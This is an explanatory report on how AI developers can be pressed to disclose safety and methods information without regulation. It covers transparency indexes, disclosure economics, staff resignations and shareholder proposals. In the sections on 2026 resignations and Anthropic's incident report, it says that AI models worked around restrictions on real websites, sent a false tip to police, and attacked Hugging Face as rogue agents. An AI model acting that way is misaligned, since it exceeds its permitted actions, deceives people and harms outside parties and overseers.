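# Getting AI developers to disclose safety and methods information without regulation: shareholder votes, public pressure, procurement and voluntary codes

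## What AI developers can disclose, and what counts as compelling them without regulation

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Before releasing a model, its staff gather the training data, train the model on large clusters of chips, adjust its behaviour and test it for abilities that could do harm, so they know far more about it than anyone outside the company. The developer publishes some of that knowledge with the model in a model card or system card, a document describing the model's training, tests, risks and safeguards. The rest stays inside the company unless somebody gives it a reason to disclose more. That reason can come from a law, or from newspapers, shareholders, customers and voluntary codes. The last four are non-regulatory channels, which are ways of obtaining disclosure without a law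 that requires it.

### Safety information and methods information

Safety information is what a developer knows about a model's dangerous capabilities, misbehaviour, test results, safeguards and incidents. Examples would be the result of a test of whether the model can help a novice make a biological weapon, or an internal account of how a model broke into an outside database. Methods information is how the developer made the model: the training data, the computing power, the techniques for training it and aligning it (getting it to behave as its makers intend), and the evaluation procedures. Examples would be a list of sources for the training text, or the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

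*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators. Companies tended to publish some evaluation of capabilities and risks but disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use the models and with what effect. AI21 Labs, one of the three best scorers, stopped disclosing its training computation in 2025, after giving a figure in 2024. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. It fell partly because the team had rewritten the indicators and added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

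The reasons for secrecy differ too. Methods information is mostly a trade secret, because a rival who learns the data mix and computing budget learns a good deal about how to build the same thing. Training data also carries legal liability. Anthropic settled one copyright suit, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion, and a published list of sources would show future claimants where to look. Developers more often withhold safety information because of security concerns or fear of embarrassment. A full account of how testers got weapons advice out of a model would help others do the same. An incident report may make the company look careless even if it contains nothing a competitor could use.

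Safety information and methods information partly overlap. A test result is safety information, but a reader cannot judge it without the test procedure, which is methods information. Wan and colleagues found that developers often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat their evaluations. None of the developers adequately disclosed how far their training data overlapped with the test questions, which matters because a model can score well on questions it has already seen.

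### Who receives it

A developer can disclose information to the public, investors, a buyer or a government tester, and a document can reach only one of these audiences.

AI developers disclose different information to different audiences. System cards are public. Some investor documents are public too, such as the prospectus in which Anthropic warned that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than oversight, but investors also receive private information. In October 2026, the public learned what OpenAI was telling investors about its revenue because unnamed sources spoke to Reuters, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. Buyers may receive technical documents that investors don't see. The EU's AI Act explicitly distinguishes between audiences. It requires developers to prepare documentation for authorities or for companies that build on their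 models, and to separately publish a summary of their training content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

Government testers can get access to a model, so they can check claims that readers of its system card have to take on trust. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS.

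Some disclosures are meant only for the government. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. They must do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The bill also exempts these summaries from California's public records law, so state officials may learn of a danger in an unreleased model without the company's customers or shareholders finding out.

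### Degrees of compulsion

Compelling someone usually means leaving them no choice. Nobody can quite do that to an AI developer without a law, so compulsion here has to be a matter of degree.

The weakest form of pressure is asking, which sometimes works. For the 2024 edition of the transparency index, the researchers asked developers to fill in a report. Fourteen companies did, and they each disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. A year later, some important companies did not send a report, and the researchers had to compile information themselves on the practices of six developers, including Anthropic and xAI.

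Anyone who doesn't want to rely on a developer's goodwill can penalize it for withholding information, through a low ranking, critical press coverage or a large shareholder vote against the board's advice. The weakness of this approach is that a company need disclose only enough to avoid the penalty. Wan and colleagues suspect this of the five big developers they scored that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. All five are in the middle of the index, perhaps because they wanted to avoid a low rank but saw no benefit in a high one.

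The third degree is a benefit that the developer gets only if it discloses, such as a contract. This is usually the strongest, because the buyer can specify which document it wants and withhold payment until it gets it, although a small contract may influence a company less than a week of bad press coverage.

At each of these degrees, the developer may lawfully refuse to disclose and accept the consequences. A statutory duty is different because the developer can't escape it by giving up a contract or ignoring its critics. The size of the penalty has little to do with this distinction, since losing a big customer could easily cost more than a fine. New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation of the state's new AI law and up to $3 million for each later one, according to The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Anthropic's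 third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $3 million every 23 minutes, according to figures in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The test is therefore whether a developer that gives up whatever was on offer breaks a law by staying silent.

When a government buying an AI model demands its test results as a term of the contract, a developer that refuses loses the sale but breaks no law. The demand is therefore non-regulatory, even if a statute orders the agency to make it, because that duty falls on the buyer. But the government also has other powers over the developer. According to CSIS, in June 2026 the US government created a voluntary framework for access to models before release, and in the same month issued an export control directive that cut off non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.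 A company deciding whether to decline a voluntary request from that government will probably consider the directive too. If refusing reliably led to an order, the request would be hard to call voluntary.

Shareholder votes count as a non-regulatory channel, even though they exist only because of a regulation. A shareholder proposal is a request that a shareholder puts to a vote of all shareholders at the annual meeting. A US securities rule, Rule 14a-8, determines when a listed company must print a proposal in its voting papers, but it does not require the company to publish the information requested in the proposal. The vote is advisory, so the board may disregard even a majority. The channel still depends on the rule, which the regulator can narrow.

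The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the hardest of these cases to classify. The European Commission presents it as a voluntary tool that lets developers who sign show they comply with the AI Act by following the code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty. The law firm AKD's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a developer that doesn't sign must demonstrate other adequate means of compliance. Most of what a signatory discloses is therefore information it would owe in some form anyway. Under the test, only what it discloses beyond the Act's requirements counts as the product of a voluntary code.

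### What the law already requires in December 2026

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. With each new model, large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can publish these summaries in a system card.

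The law leaves considerable gaps. A developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided it describes and justifies the cuts. It may not redact something merely because it is embarrassing, but it decides for itself what to cut. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but not to the public. The definition of an incident is narrow, and in many cases would not cover a model that got into someone else's database without hurting anyone. The required disclosures don't include training data or computing power, although a separate California law obliges developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data. The threshold is also high. The training run that AI21 Labs described in 2024 would have had to be roughly 170 times larger to meet it.

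The EU AI Act requires more methods information. Since 2 August 2025, developers have had to publish a summary of their training content, though models already on the market have two more years to comply, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. The Commission gained the power to enforce this in August 2026. Amendments that summer postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but left the duties on general-purpose models unchanged, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. The legal duty had not led every developer to publish the summary in the year before enforcement began. By late August, the Commission had sent formal information requests to more than 30 companies that had not published it, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

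New York's RAISE Act has been signed and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and all frontier developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours. An Illinois law that starts at the same time imposes similar duties and also requires independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. No federal statute imposes such duties, and KPMG (2026) warns that federal policy could still override some of the state laws.

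### The attribution problem

Once these laws require a document, its publication is no longer evidence that softer channels worked. For example, if shareholders ask a company for a report on catastrophic risk and it publishes one in March 2026, SB 53 explains the publication just as well as the shareholders' request does. Before SB 53 took effect in January, the same report would have been at least a hint that the shareholders had some effect.

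Voluntary disclosure may also deserve some credit for what the statutes now require. SB 53 opens with a finding that the major developers had already voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry practice, though not all of them reported consistently. Lawfare likewise describes the law as formalizing what a few companies such as Anthropic did voluntarily and forcing the others to follow. CSIS found the same pattern across the American states, where bills that mirrored industry practice became law and more demanding ones failed. But companies could see legislation coming, and some may have published early to shape it or make it look unnecessary, in which case the threat of law prompted the disclosure. Nobody has a reliable way to tell such disclosures from those companies would have made anyway.

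Some disclosures are still some evidence that pressure other than regulation had an effect. These include documents published before any legal duty applied, documents from companies the laws do not reach, and detail beyond the legal minimum. Developers have room to add such detail because they still largely decide how much a framework contains. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management and to disclose the evidence behind it. The most persuasive case would be a company that published something no law required, soon after a specific request, while similar companies that had received no such request published nothing comparable.

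### Who owns the main developers

A company's ownership determines which channels can influence it, because a shareholder vote works only if shareholders can outvote the people in charge or at least embarrass them.

| Ownership | Developers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Widely held | Microsoft, Amazon | Listed; no founder has a majority of the votes |
| Listed but founder-controlled | Alphabet (Google), Meta, SpaceX (xAI), Anthropic | SpaceX listed in June 2026, Anthropic on 19 November 2026 |
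| Preparing to list | OpenAI | Confidential filing in June 2026; no listing yet |
| Unlisted | Mistral, DeepSeek | No public shareholders |

Anthropic is the most recent addition to its row. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) calls it the first publicly traded frontier AI company, but this is true only if you exclude the larger groups that own Google DeepMind and xAI. Anthropic's seven co-founders own about a tenth of the company and hold 50.1% of the vote.

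OpenAI could go public as early as 2027. When it announced its confidential filing, it said it might wait because there were "things we want to do that are likely easier as a private company", according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT owner OpenAI may delay IPO until 2027 on tech stock volatility*. It did not say what those things were.

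## Public pressure and the cost of staying silent

Anyone can put public pressure on an AI developer, whoever owns it. A journalist doesn't need shares in a company or a contract with it to ask why it has published no safety tests for its new model. Whether the company answers depends on how much it would lose by staying silent, and economists have a well-known argument that it should lose a great deal.

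### Why silence should give a firm away

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) summarizes an argument that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981. The firm with the best news announces it, so the audience concludes that every silent firm has less good news. The firm with the second-best news would then rather announce it than be grouped with the rest, and this process, which economists call unravelling, continues until every firm has disclosed.

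Suppose that the safety of developers' models runs evenly from 0 to 100, that each developer knows its own figure, and that outsiders assume a silent developer is average among the silent ones. While everyone is silent, the average is 50, so every developer above 50 gains by publishing. Outsiders can work out that the developers still silent are between 0 and 50, so they lower their estimate to 25. Developers between 25 and 50 then have a reason to publish, and the estimate falls to 12.5. After seven rounds, only developers below 1 are still silent. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, proves that the process can't stop partway. The average of everyone below a cut-off is always lower than the cut-off, so a developer just below it always does better by publishing.

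Outsiders in this story don't need inside information or legal powers, only suspicion. But the argument does rest on several premises:

- The firm has the information, and outsiders know that it does.
- The firm can stay silent but can't lie, because outsiders can check what it publishes or punish a falsehood.
- Publishing costs the firm nothing.
- Everyone agrees on which results are good, and the firm knows what they think.
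- Outsiders draw the suspicious conclusion, and the firm cares about their opinion.

### When silence is safe

Robert Verrecchia worked out in 1983 what happens when publishing carries a penalty. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and a developer loses c points by publishing, so a developer of quality x is left with x − c. If everyone below some cut-off T stays silent, outsiders rate the silent developers at their average, T/2. A developer exactly at the cut-off does equally well either way, so T − c = T/2, which gives T = 2c. With a penalty of 20, every developer below 40 stays silent, and outsiders rate them all at 20. A developer at 39 could prove that it is nearly twice as good as outsiders suppose, but it would be left with 19, one point less than it gets by staying silent. Once the penalty reaches 50, nobody publishes.

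In the same calculation, if a point of reputation is worth w to the developer, the cut-off becomes 2c/w, so a company that cares half as much about its reputation behaves as though publishing cost it twice as much. Critics can get developers to disclose more by lowering the cost of publishing, or by making their own opinion matter more to developers, for instance when customers and job applicants share it.

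In 1985 Ronald Dye described another way firms can hide bad results, even when publishing is free. It works when some firms don't have the information and can't prove that they don't. Suppose 1,000 developers have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and 100 of them, averaging 50, never ran the tests. The roughly 216 informed developers who score below 24, averaging 12, stay silent. Outsiders see 316 silent developers with a combined average of 24, so an informed developer below 24 would only lower its rating by disclosing its score. One ignorant developer in ten is enough to let nearly a quarter of the others hide their scores. If half the developers are ignorant, the cut-off rises to about 41.

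### Which premises fail for AI developers

Smith suggests explaining a firm's silence by the cost of disclosure when the firm plainly has the information, and by Dye's model when outsiders can't tell whether it does. Clinical trials are an example of the second case, because they produce results at unpredictable times. This distinction applies well to AI developers.

OpenAI surely knows how much computing power it used to train a model, so if it doesn't publish the figure, the most likely reason is that publishing would harm it. Google told Wan and colleagues, the team behind the Foundation Model Transparency Index, that its computing figures, combined with details of architecture and data, could help competitors and bad actors reconstruct its approach. There is also no agreed standard for which methods information is good or bad. A larger training run, for example, is neither safer nor more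 dangerous in itself, so a reader can't conclude much from a missing number. Silence about training data is more suspicious, because it may mean that the developer used pirated books, but a developer that expects a list of sources to bring lawsuits will prefer the suspicion.

Outsiders often don't know whether a developer has any safety information to disclose. Of the 13 developers that Wan and colleagues scored in 2025, 12 published evaluations of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and reported the results when the model came out. Outsiders can't tell whether each of the other nine found nothing, found something alarming or never looked. This is almost exactly Dye's case. It also gives developers a reason to test less, because a developer that hasn't tested can honestly say it has nothing to disclose.

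The premise that firms can't lie is doubtful too. *What the Seller Won’t Tell You* (2008), Milgrom's later survey of the theory, deals with sellers who provide verifiable information, but a reader of a system card can verify very little. Only IBM published a risk evaluation that outsiders could repeat. Audiences also disagree about what counts as good news. A finding that a model is good at breaking into computers will worry a regulator and may well excite an investor. A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog discusses this kind of uncertainty, in which a firm that can't predict its audience's preferences may find it safest to say nothing. A long list of discovered faults is just as hard to interpret, because it could come from a dangerous model or from a careful tester.

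The argument seems to work only for capability results. Smith notes that when a firm's good news is bad news for its rivals, both investors and competition push it to publish. High benchmark scores are this kind of news, and nearly every developer publishes them.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index as a test

The Foundation Model Transparency Index allows a rough check on all this, because it counts what companies disclose, whether or not it is flattering. Each of its 100 indicators is a yes-or-no question. In 2025, 34 of them concerned the resources that went into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concerned the model and its risks, and 36 concerned its distribution and use. Two members of the team scored each company on each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then object or supply more information, which raised their scores by almost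 ten points on average.

Companies' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. In the first edition, the best of ten companies got 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. If people assumed that silent companies were hiding something bad, companies would have reason to disclose almost everything, and the scores would be close to 100.

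These averages aren't directly comparable from year to year. In 2023 the researchers looked only for information that was already public, so the new disclosures in the companies' 2024 reports account for much of the rise. In the 2025 rewrite only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team made several of the others stricter. Companies had previously earned a point for describing their model's abilities in terms as vague as "text generation". The companies assessed also changed, and reports that the researchers had to compile themselves scored about half as much as those that companies prepared.

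Changes in scoring can't explain all of the decline, because Wan and colleagues found companies withholding facts that they had given a year earlier. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data. Meta had said that it used 16,000 chips of a particular type for Llama 2, the model scored in 2024. For Llama 4, scored in 2025, it gave the chip type and the total hours but not the number of chips.

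IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the history of the index, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. A disadvantage shared by the whole industry can't easily explain such a wide range. Stanford HAI concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to care about it. That conclusion may be premature, because some companies could lose far more than others by publishing. IBM disclosed that its Granite model, which is small by current standards, cost about $10 million to build. A rival at the frontier would learn little from IBM's methods. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, whose methods are worth far more, each earned at most three of the 34 points for data, computing power and other resources. In general, the models that seem to have used the most computing power came from the developers that disclosed least about it. Developers that sell mainly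 to businesses also scored higher, probably because their customers ask for the information.

Wan and colleagues suspect that the five large developers in the Frontier Model Forum, which scored between 31 and 46, disclose only enough to avoid a low rank. The researchers had no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose, although Anthropic and OpenAI got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators. The suspicion is plausible but can't fully explain the scores, because Mistral and xAI are also prominent and evidently weren't deterred by a place near the bottom. Another possible explanation is that large companies have the staff to write usage and privacy policies, which earn points, but also have valuable training secrets, which they lose points for keeping. That would put them in the middle even if they ignored the ranking.

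Companies can also avoid a bad score by not taking part. In 2025, seven of the 23 developers the team contacted agreed to submit reports, a rate of 30%, compared with 74% the year before, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The researchers scored six of the others anyway because of their importance, but Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia declined and received no score. One company said its team was too busy, and another said it did not regard itself as an AI developer. Few people notice that Microsoft is missing from the ranking, whereas in the economists' model the audience would assume the worst of a company that refused.

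One result suggests that the index itself prompted companies to disclose safety information. Earlier researchers had checked whether 16 companies were keeping a promise to the Biden administration to protect their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. By the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 had published nothing about it. A year later, eight of the 13 companies in the index described their protections, and Wan and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to disclosures that companies made for the index. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, several companies answered a specific question about a matter they often call sensitive, though no law required it. Even Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding information on other indicators, gave enough detail to earn the point.

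No 2026 edition of the index seems to have appeared by early December, so it can't yet show whether the new laws in California and the EU have changed how much developers disclose.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year with the stated aim of creating reputational pressure. For the latest edition of its *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. The experts judge how good a company's practices are, so a developer that fully describes a weak safety plan could earn points from the Stanford team but fail this index.

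| Developer | Transparency index, 2024 | Transparency index, 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Grade for information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | not graded | not graded |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | C+ | B+ |
| Google | 47 | 41 | C | B- |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | C | B- |
| DeepSeek | not scored | 32 | F | D- |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | D+ | D+ |
| Alibaba | not scored | 26 | D- | D |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | F | D- |
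| xAI | not scored | 14 | F | D |

Although the two groups of graders ask different things, Anthropic leads the large developers in both and Mistral and xAI do badly in both. Bad marks seem to have had little effect on xAI, which fell from fourth place to seventh between the winter and summer editions. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, but the ranking may not be the reason. California's SB 53 took effect between the two editions and required large developers to publish safety frameworks, which gave Meta a legal reason to improve.

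The questionnaire provides cleaner evidence. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies answered it for the first time in the December 2025 winter edition, before the California law applied, and that their answers gave the public new information. Like the Stanford researchers, the institute got results by sending companies a list of questions.

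Public pressure was much less effective at holding companies to their earlier promises. The July reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models came close to certain dangers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built anything durable to replace it. Anthropic still kept first place. Because companies are graded against one another, they can all weaken their promises without losing rank.

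### Google's late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, although it had signed the Seoul commitments on AI safety the year before. When reporters asked about this in early April, Google called the release experimental and said it would publish the card once the model was generally available. It published a short card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and a fuller one on 28 April, both before the model became generally available in June.

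Google published the model card about two months earlier than it had said it would, after critical press coverage and with no law requiring a card. This is reasonable evidence that the coverage sped up publication, but it isn't conclusive, because Google had widened access to the model in the meantime and might have decided that a wider release needed a card.

The better-known protest came too late to have had this effect, because both cards had already been public for four months. In late August 2025, 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. When Wan and colleagues finished scoring Gemini 2.5 that September, Google still got no point for reporting risk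 results at release, which it was too late to fix, or for naming the outside parties it had hired to evaluate risks, which it could still have done quickly.

### The resignations of 2026

Employees know much of what the company knows, and they can speak when the company stays silent. The economists' model omits them because it treats the firm as a single person deciding whether to talk.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced his resignation on social media on 7 September 2026 and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Within two days, two senior colleagues still at Anthropic had publicly backed parts of his account (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance of AI killing all humans within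 a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, the head of another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more worried.

Hubinger was answering Coxon, so it is clear what prompted the response, but it came from individuals. The company did not immediately comment, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. The public also got fairly little safety information. It learned that senior staff were frightened and that a plan was missing, which is important, but it got no test results or documents. Some of the fear was already on record, since more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers had signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow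 automated AI development.

Speaking out was expensive for Coxon, who told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested. His post had more than 115 million views by the time he spoke to Axios. Few campaigners can reach an audience of that size, and few employees can afford to give up shares in a company preparing to list at a valuation near $2 trillion. Disclosure that depends on such people will happen rarely and unpredictably.

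David Robinson's departure from OpenAI bears more directly on published documents, because he led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of the company's launches. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, he argued that AI companies were not careful enough and that OpenAI hurried from one launch to the next with too little room for care. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he thought that the company's practice of releasing models and then finding and fixing problems guaranteed periodic failures, and that these were getting bigger. OpenAI answered only that it was continuing to strengthen its safety measures.

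OpenAI had already disclosed a good deal that autumn, in the weeks before Robinson's essay appeared. It had cancelled a model over safety problems that emerged in testing, halted training of its most advanced models and notified more than 100 institutions about rogue agents, according to The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. The essay can't have caused any of this. The incidents themselves are a likelier cause, above all the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, because a developer gains little from hiding an attack once the victim knows about it.

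Other staff had reason to be cautious about following him. Bot Mutiny also relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had parted with three safety researchers over an alleged leak, though nobody has reported a link between their case and Robinson's. Whether or not that decision was justified, a researcher considering telling a journalist about a failed test will have noticed it.

### Anthropic's report on unintended actions

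On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It disclosed that Claude, its model, had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, during tests and in the company's own work. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

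In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up in spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

No outsider seems to have been asking about the tip. The message was in a spam folder, so it had given the police no reason to suspect an AI company, and the incident probably fell outside SB 53's narrow definition. If the argument about silence is right, Anthropic should have kept quiet, because nobody knew it had anything to reveal.

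General scrutiny may explain why Anthropic didn't stay silent. By early September the public already knew that models at both Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unauthorised actions in the real world, and the two companies had paused some training while they investigated, as Nolan reported. An investigation into known incidents could easily have turned up others. Anthropic was also six weeks from selling shares to the public. Companies that list in the US must disclose material risks to investors, and new shareholders would have been unhappy to discover an undisclosed incident involving the police. Public pressure probably influenced how much Anthropic published and when, but securities law and ordinary prudence also favoured disclosure, and no one outside the company can tell how much each mattered.

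### Whether pressure punishes candour

Critics say that public pressure leads companies to look transparent without being so, and that it hurts the companies that are transparent. There is evidence for both claims.

Companies get credit for presentation. Every developer in the 2025 transparency index earned the points for publishing terms of use and a change log, which any company's lawyers and engineers would want anyway. None earned the point for disclosing the overlap between training data and test questions, which matters far more to a reader. Wan and colleagues observed that companies' answers had grown longer, and that almost all of IBM's followed the format of the examples in the researchers' template. That doesn't make IBM's answers false, but a company that tailors its answers to the index will score higher than an equally open one that doesn't.

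The penalty for candour may be more serious. Anthropic searched its own records for problems, published what it found and got headlines in October about lying to the police. A developer that had never searched its records would have avoided such headlines. Wan and colleagues suggest that developers report less about risks than capabilities partly because publishing a risk can help someone sue them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) records the same worry among workshop participants, who thought that without legal protection companies may have strong reasons to suppress information that would help everyone anticipate dangers.

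One response is to spare the company the publicity. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes that developers report dangerous findings to government alone, and that reports shared with other developers and experts omit the company's name. Specialists would probably learn of more incidents this way, but excluding the public would also remove the pressure that makes a reluctant company report anything.

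Defenders of public pressure can answer that candour has its own rewards. Smith points out that managers disclose bad news much more often than the standard models predict, perhaps because they want a reputation for being forthcoming or fear lawsuits over withheld news. The Safety Index gives this some support. Anthropic has published more embarrassing material about its models than most of its rivals, and it has the best grade for information sharing. Its openness didn't stop the graders from giving it a D+ for its preparations against existential risk. The makers of an index can also make it harder for companies to score well through presentation. The Stanford team now counts an evaluation as reproducible only if the company provides the code and prompts behind it, and most companies lost the point after this change.

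The objection is therefore stronger for incidents than for rankings. A ranking lists its questions in advance, and a company that refuses to answer loses points whether its answer would have been good or bad. The public usually learns of an incident only when the company discloses it, so all the blame falls on companies that disclose. Critics can partly correct for this by directing their anger at concealment and delay, as the Philadelphia police did when they complained that Anthropic had taken two months.

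## How a shareholder proposal works and who may file one

If a shareholder follows Rule 14a-8, a listed US company must include their proposal in its proxy statement, the document it sends to all shareholders before the annual meeting, unless it has a permitted reason to leave it out. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the first version of this rule in 1942. In September 2026 it proposed abolishing the rule. Over the previous year and a half, its staff had made it easier for companies to exclude proposals.

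### From filing to vote

Suppose a shareholder wants Alphabet, Google's parent company, to report on how it tests its Gemini models for dangerous abilities, and Alphabet follows its 2026 timetable again in 2027. Most of the steps come from the text of the SEC's rule, *Shareholder proposals*.

To file a proposal, a shareholder must have owned at least $2,000 worth of voting shares for three years, $15,000 worth for two years or $25,000 worth for one year. Shareholders can't pool their holdings to reach these figures. Before the SEC changed the rule in 2020, $2,000 worth held for one year was enough. Many individuals can still afford to file. Individuals submitted 41% of the 514 US proposals that Minerva Analytics, a research firm, counted in the first nine months of 2025, according to Grogan-Fenn's *SEC Hands Companies Power to Exclude Shareholder Proposals, Sparking Investor Backlash* (2025).

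The holding period delays proposals at newly listed companies. Investors who bought Anthropic shares on their first day of trading, 19 November 2026, can't file a proposal until November 2027, so they probably can't put one to a vote before the 2028 annual meeting.

The proposal and its supporting argument together can't exceed 500 words, and each person may file only one proposal per meeting. Alphabet must receive it at least 120 days before the anniversary of its last proxy statement. That statement was dated 24 April 2026, so the deadline is 25 December 2026. The shareholder must promise to keep the shares until the meeting and offer times to talk to the company.

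Alphabet can now print the proposal, negotiate or try to exclude it. In a negotiation, the shareholder usually offers to withdraw the proposal if the company meets part of the request. For example, the National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC), a conservative group, withdrew a proposal on renewable energy at Apple after the company agreed to improve some wording in its disclosures. The Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026) likens these settlements to private contracts. Nobody keeps a central record of them, and the parties often keep the terms secret. The results of shareholder proposals are therefore hard to measure, since a company may have published something in exchange for the withdrawal of a proposal that the public never heard about.

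To exclude the proposal, Alphabet must give its reasons to the SEC and the shareholder at least 80 days before it files its proxy statement, or by about 3 February. The rule lists 13 grounds for exclusion, and Alphabet must show that one of them applies. If the proposal only has a missing document or a similar defect, Alphabet must point it out within 14 days, and the shareholder then has 14 days to fix it.

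If Alphabet prints the proposal, the board may print its own argument for voting against it. Alphabet must send the shareholder a copy of this argument at least 30 days before filing the proxy statement, so the shareholder has time to complain to the SEC about false claims.

Large investors face hundreds of proposals each year and rarely study each one. Many vote according to a standard policy or follow the recommendations of a proxy adviser, a firm that researches company ballots for investors. The two main advisers are Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis. Their recommendations can also put pressure on directors to act on a vote. ISS generally advises shareholders to withhold votes from directors who don't implement a proposal that won a majority, and Glass Lewis expects the board to respond in some way to any proposal with more than 30% support.

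The shareholder or a representative must present the proposal at the meeting. If neither attends without a good excuse, Alphabet may refuse that shareholder's proposals for the next two years. The vote is advisory because state law has the board manage the company. A proposal that ordered Alphabet to publish its tests would generally be improper, so about 98% of proposals are worded as requests or recommendations.

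A shareholder whose proposal fails can file it again, but the company may exclude a proposal on substantially the same subject if the last vote took place within the past three years and support was below a minimum. The minimum is 5% if shareholders have voted on the subject once in the past five years, 15% if they have voted twice and 25% if they have voted three or more times.

These minimums are harder to reach where founders control the votes, because the rule counts their votes too. Alphabet's founders held 52.9% of the voting power at the 2026 meeting, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). If everyone votes and the founders vote against, a proposal needs 32% of the remaining votes to reach the 15% minimum and 53% to reach the 25% minimum. NLPC's proposal that Alphabet assess the risks of misusing outside data to build AI got just over 12%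 in both 2025 and 2026. Alphabet may therefore exclude it in 2027, and so may Meta, where it got about 10%. Glass Lewis found that no other AI proposal at these companies in 2026 had more support among minority shareholders.

### Ordinary business and micromanagement

Companies most often try to exclude proposals by arguing that they concern "ordinary business", such as hiring, the choice of suppliers or decisions about products. The exclusion exists because shareholders who meet once a year can't sensibly run a company from day to day. A proposal on such a matter can still go to a vote if it raises a significant enough social issue and doesn't try to micromanage the company.

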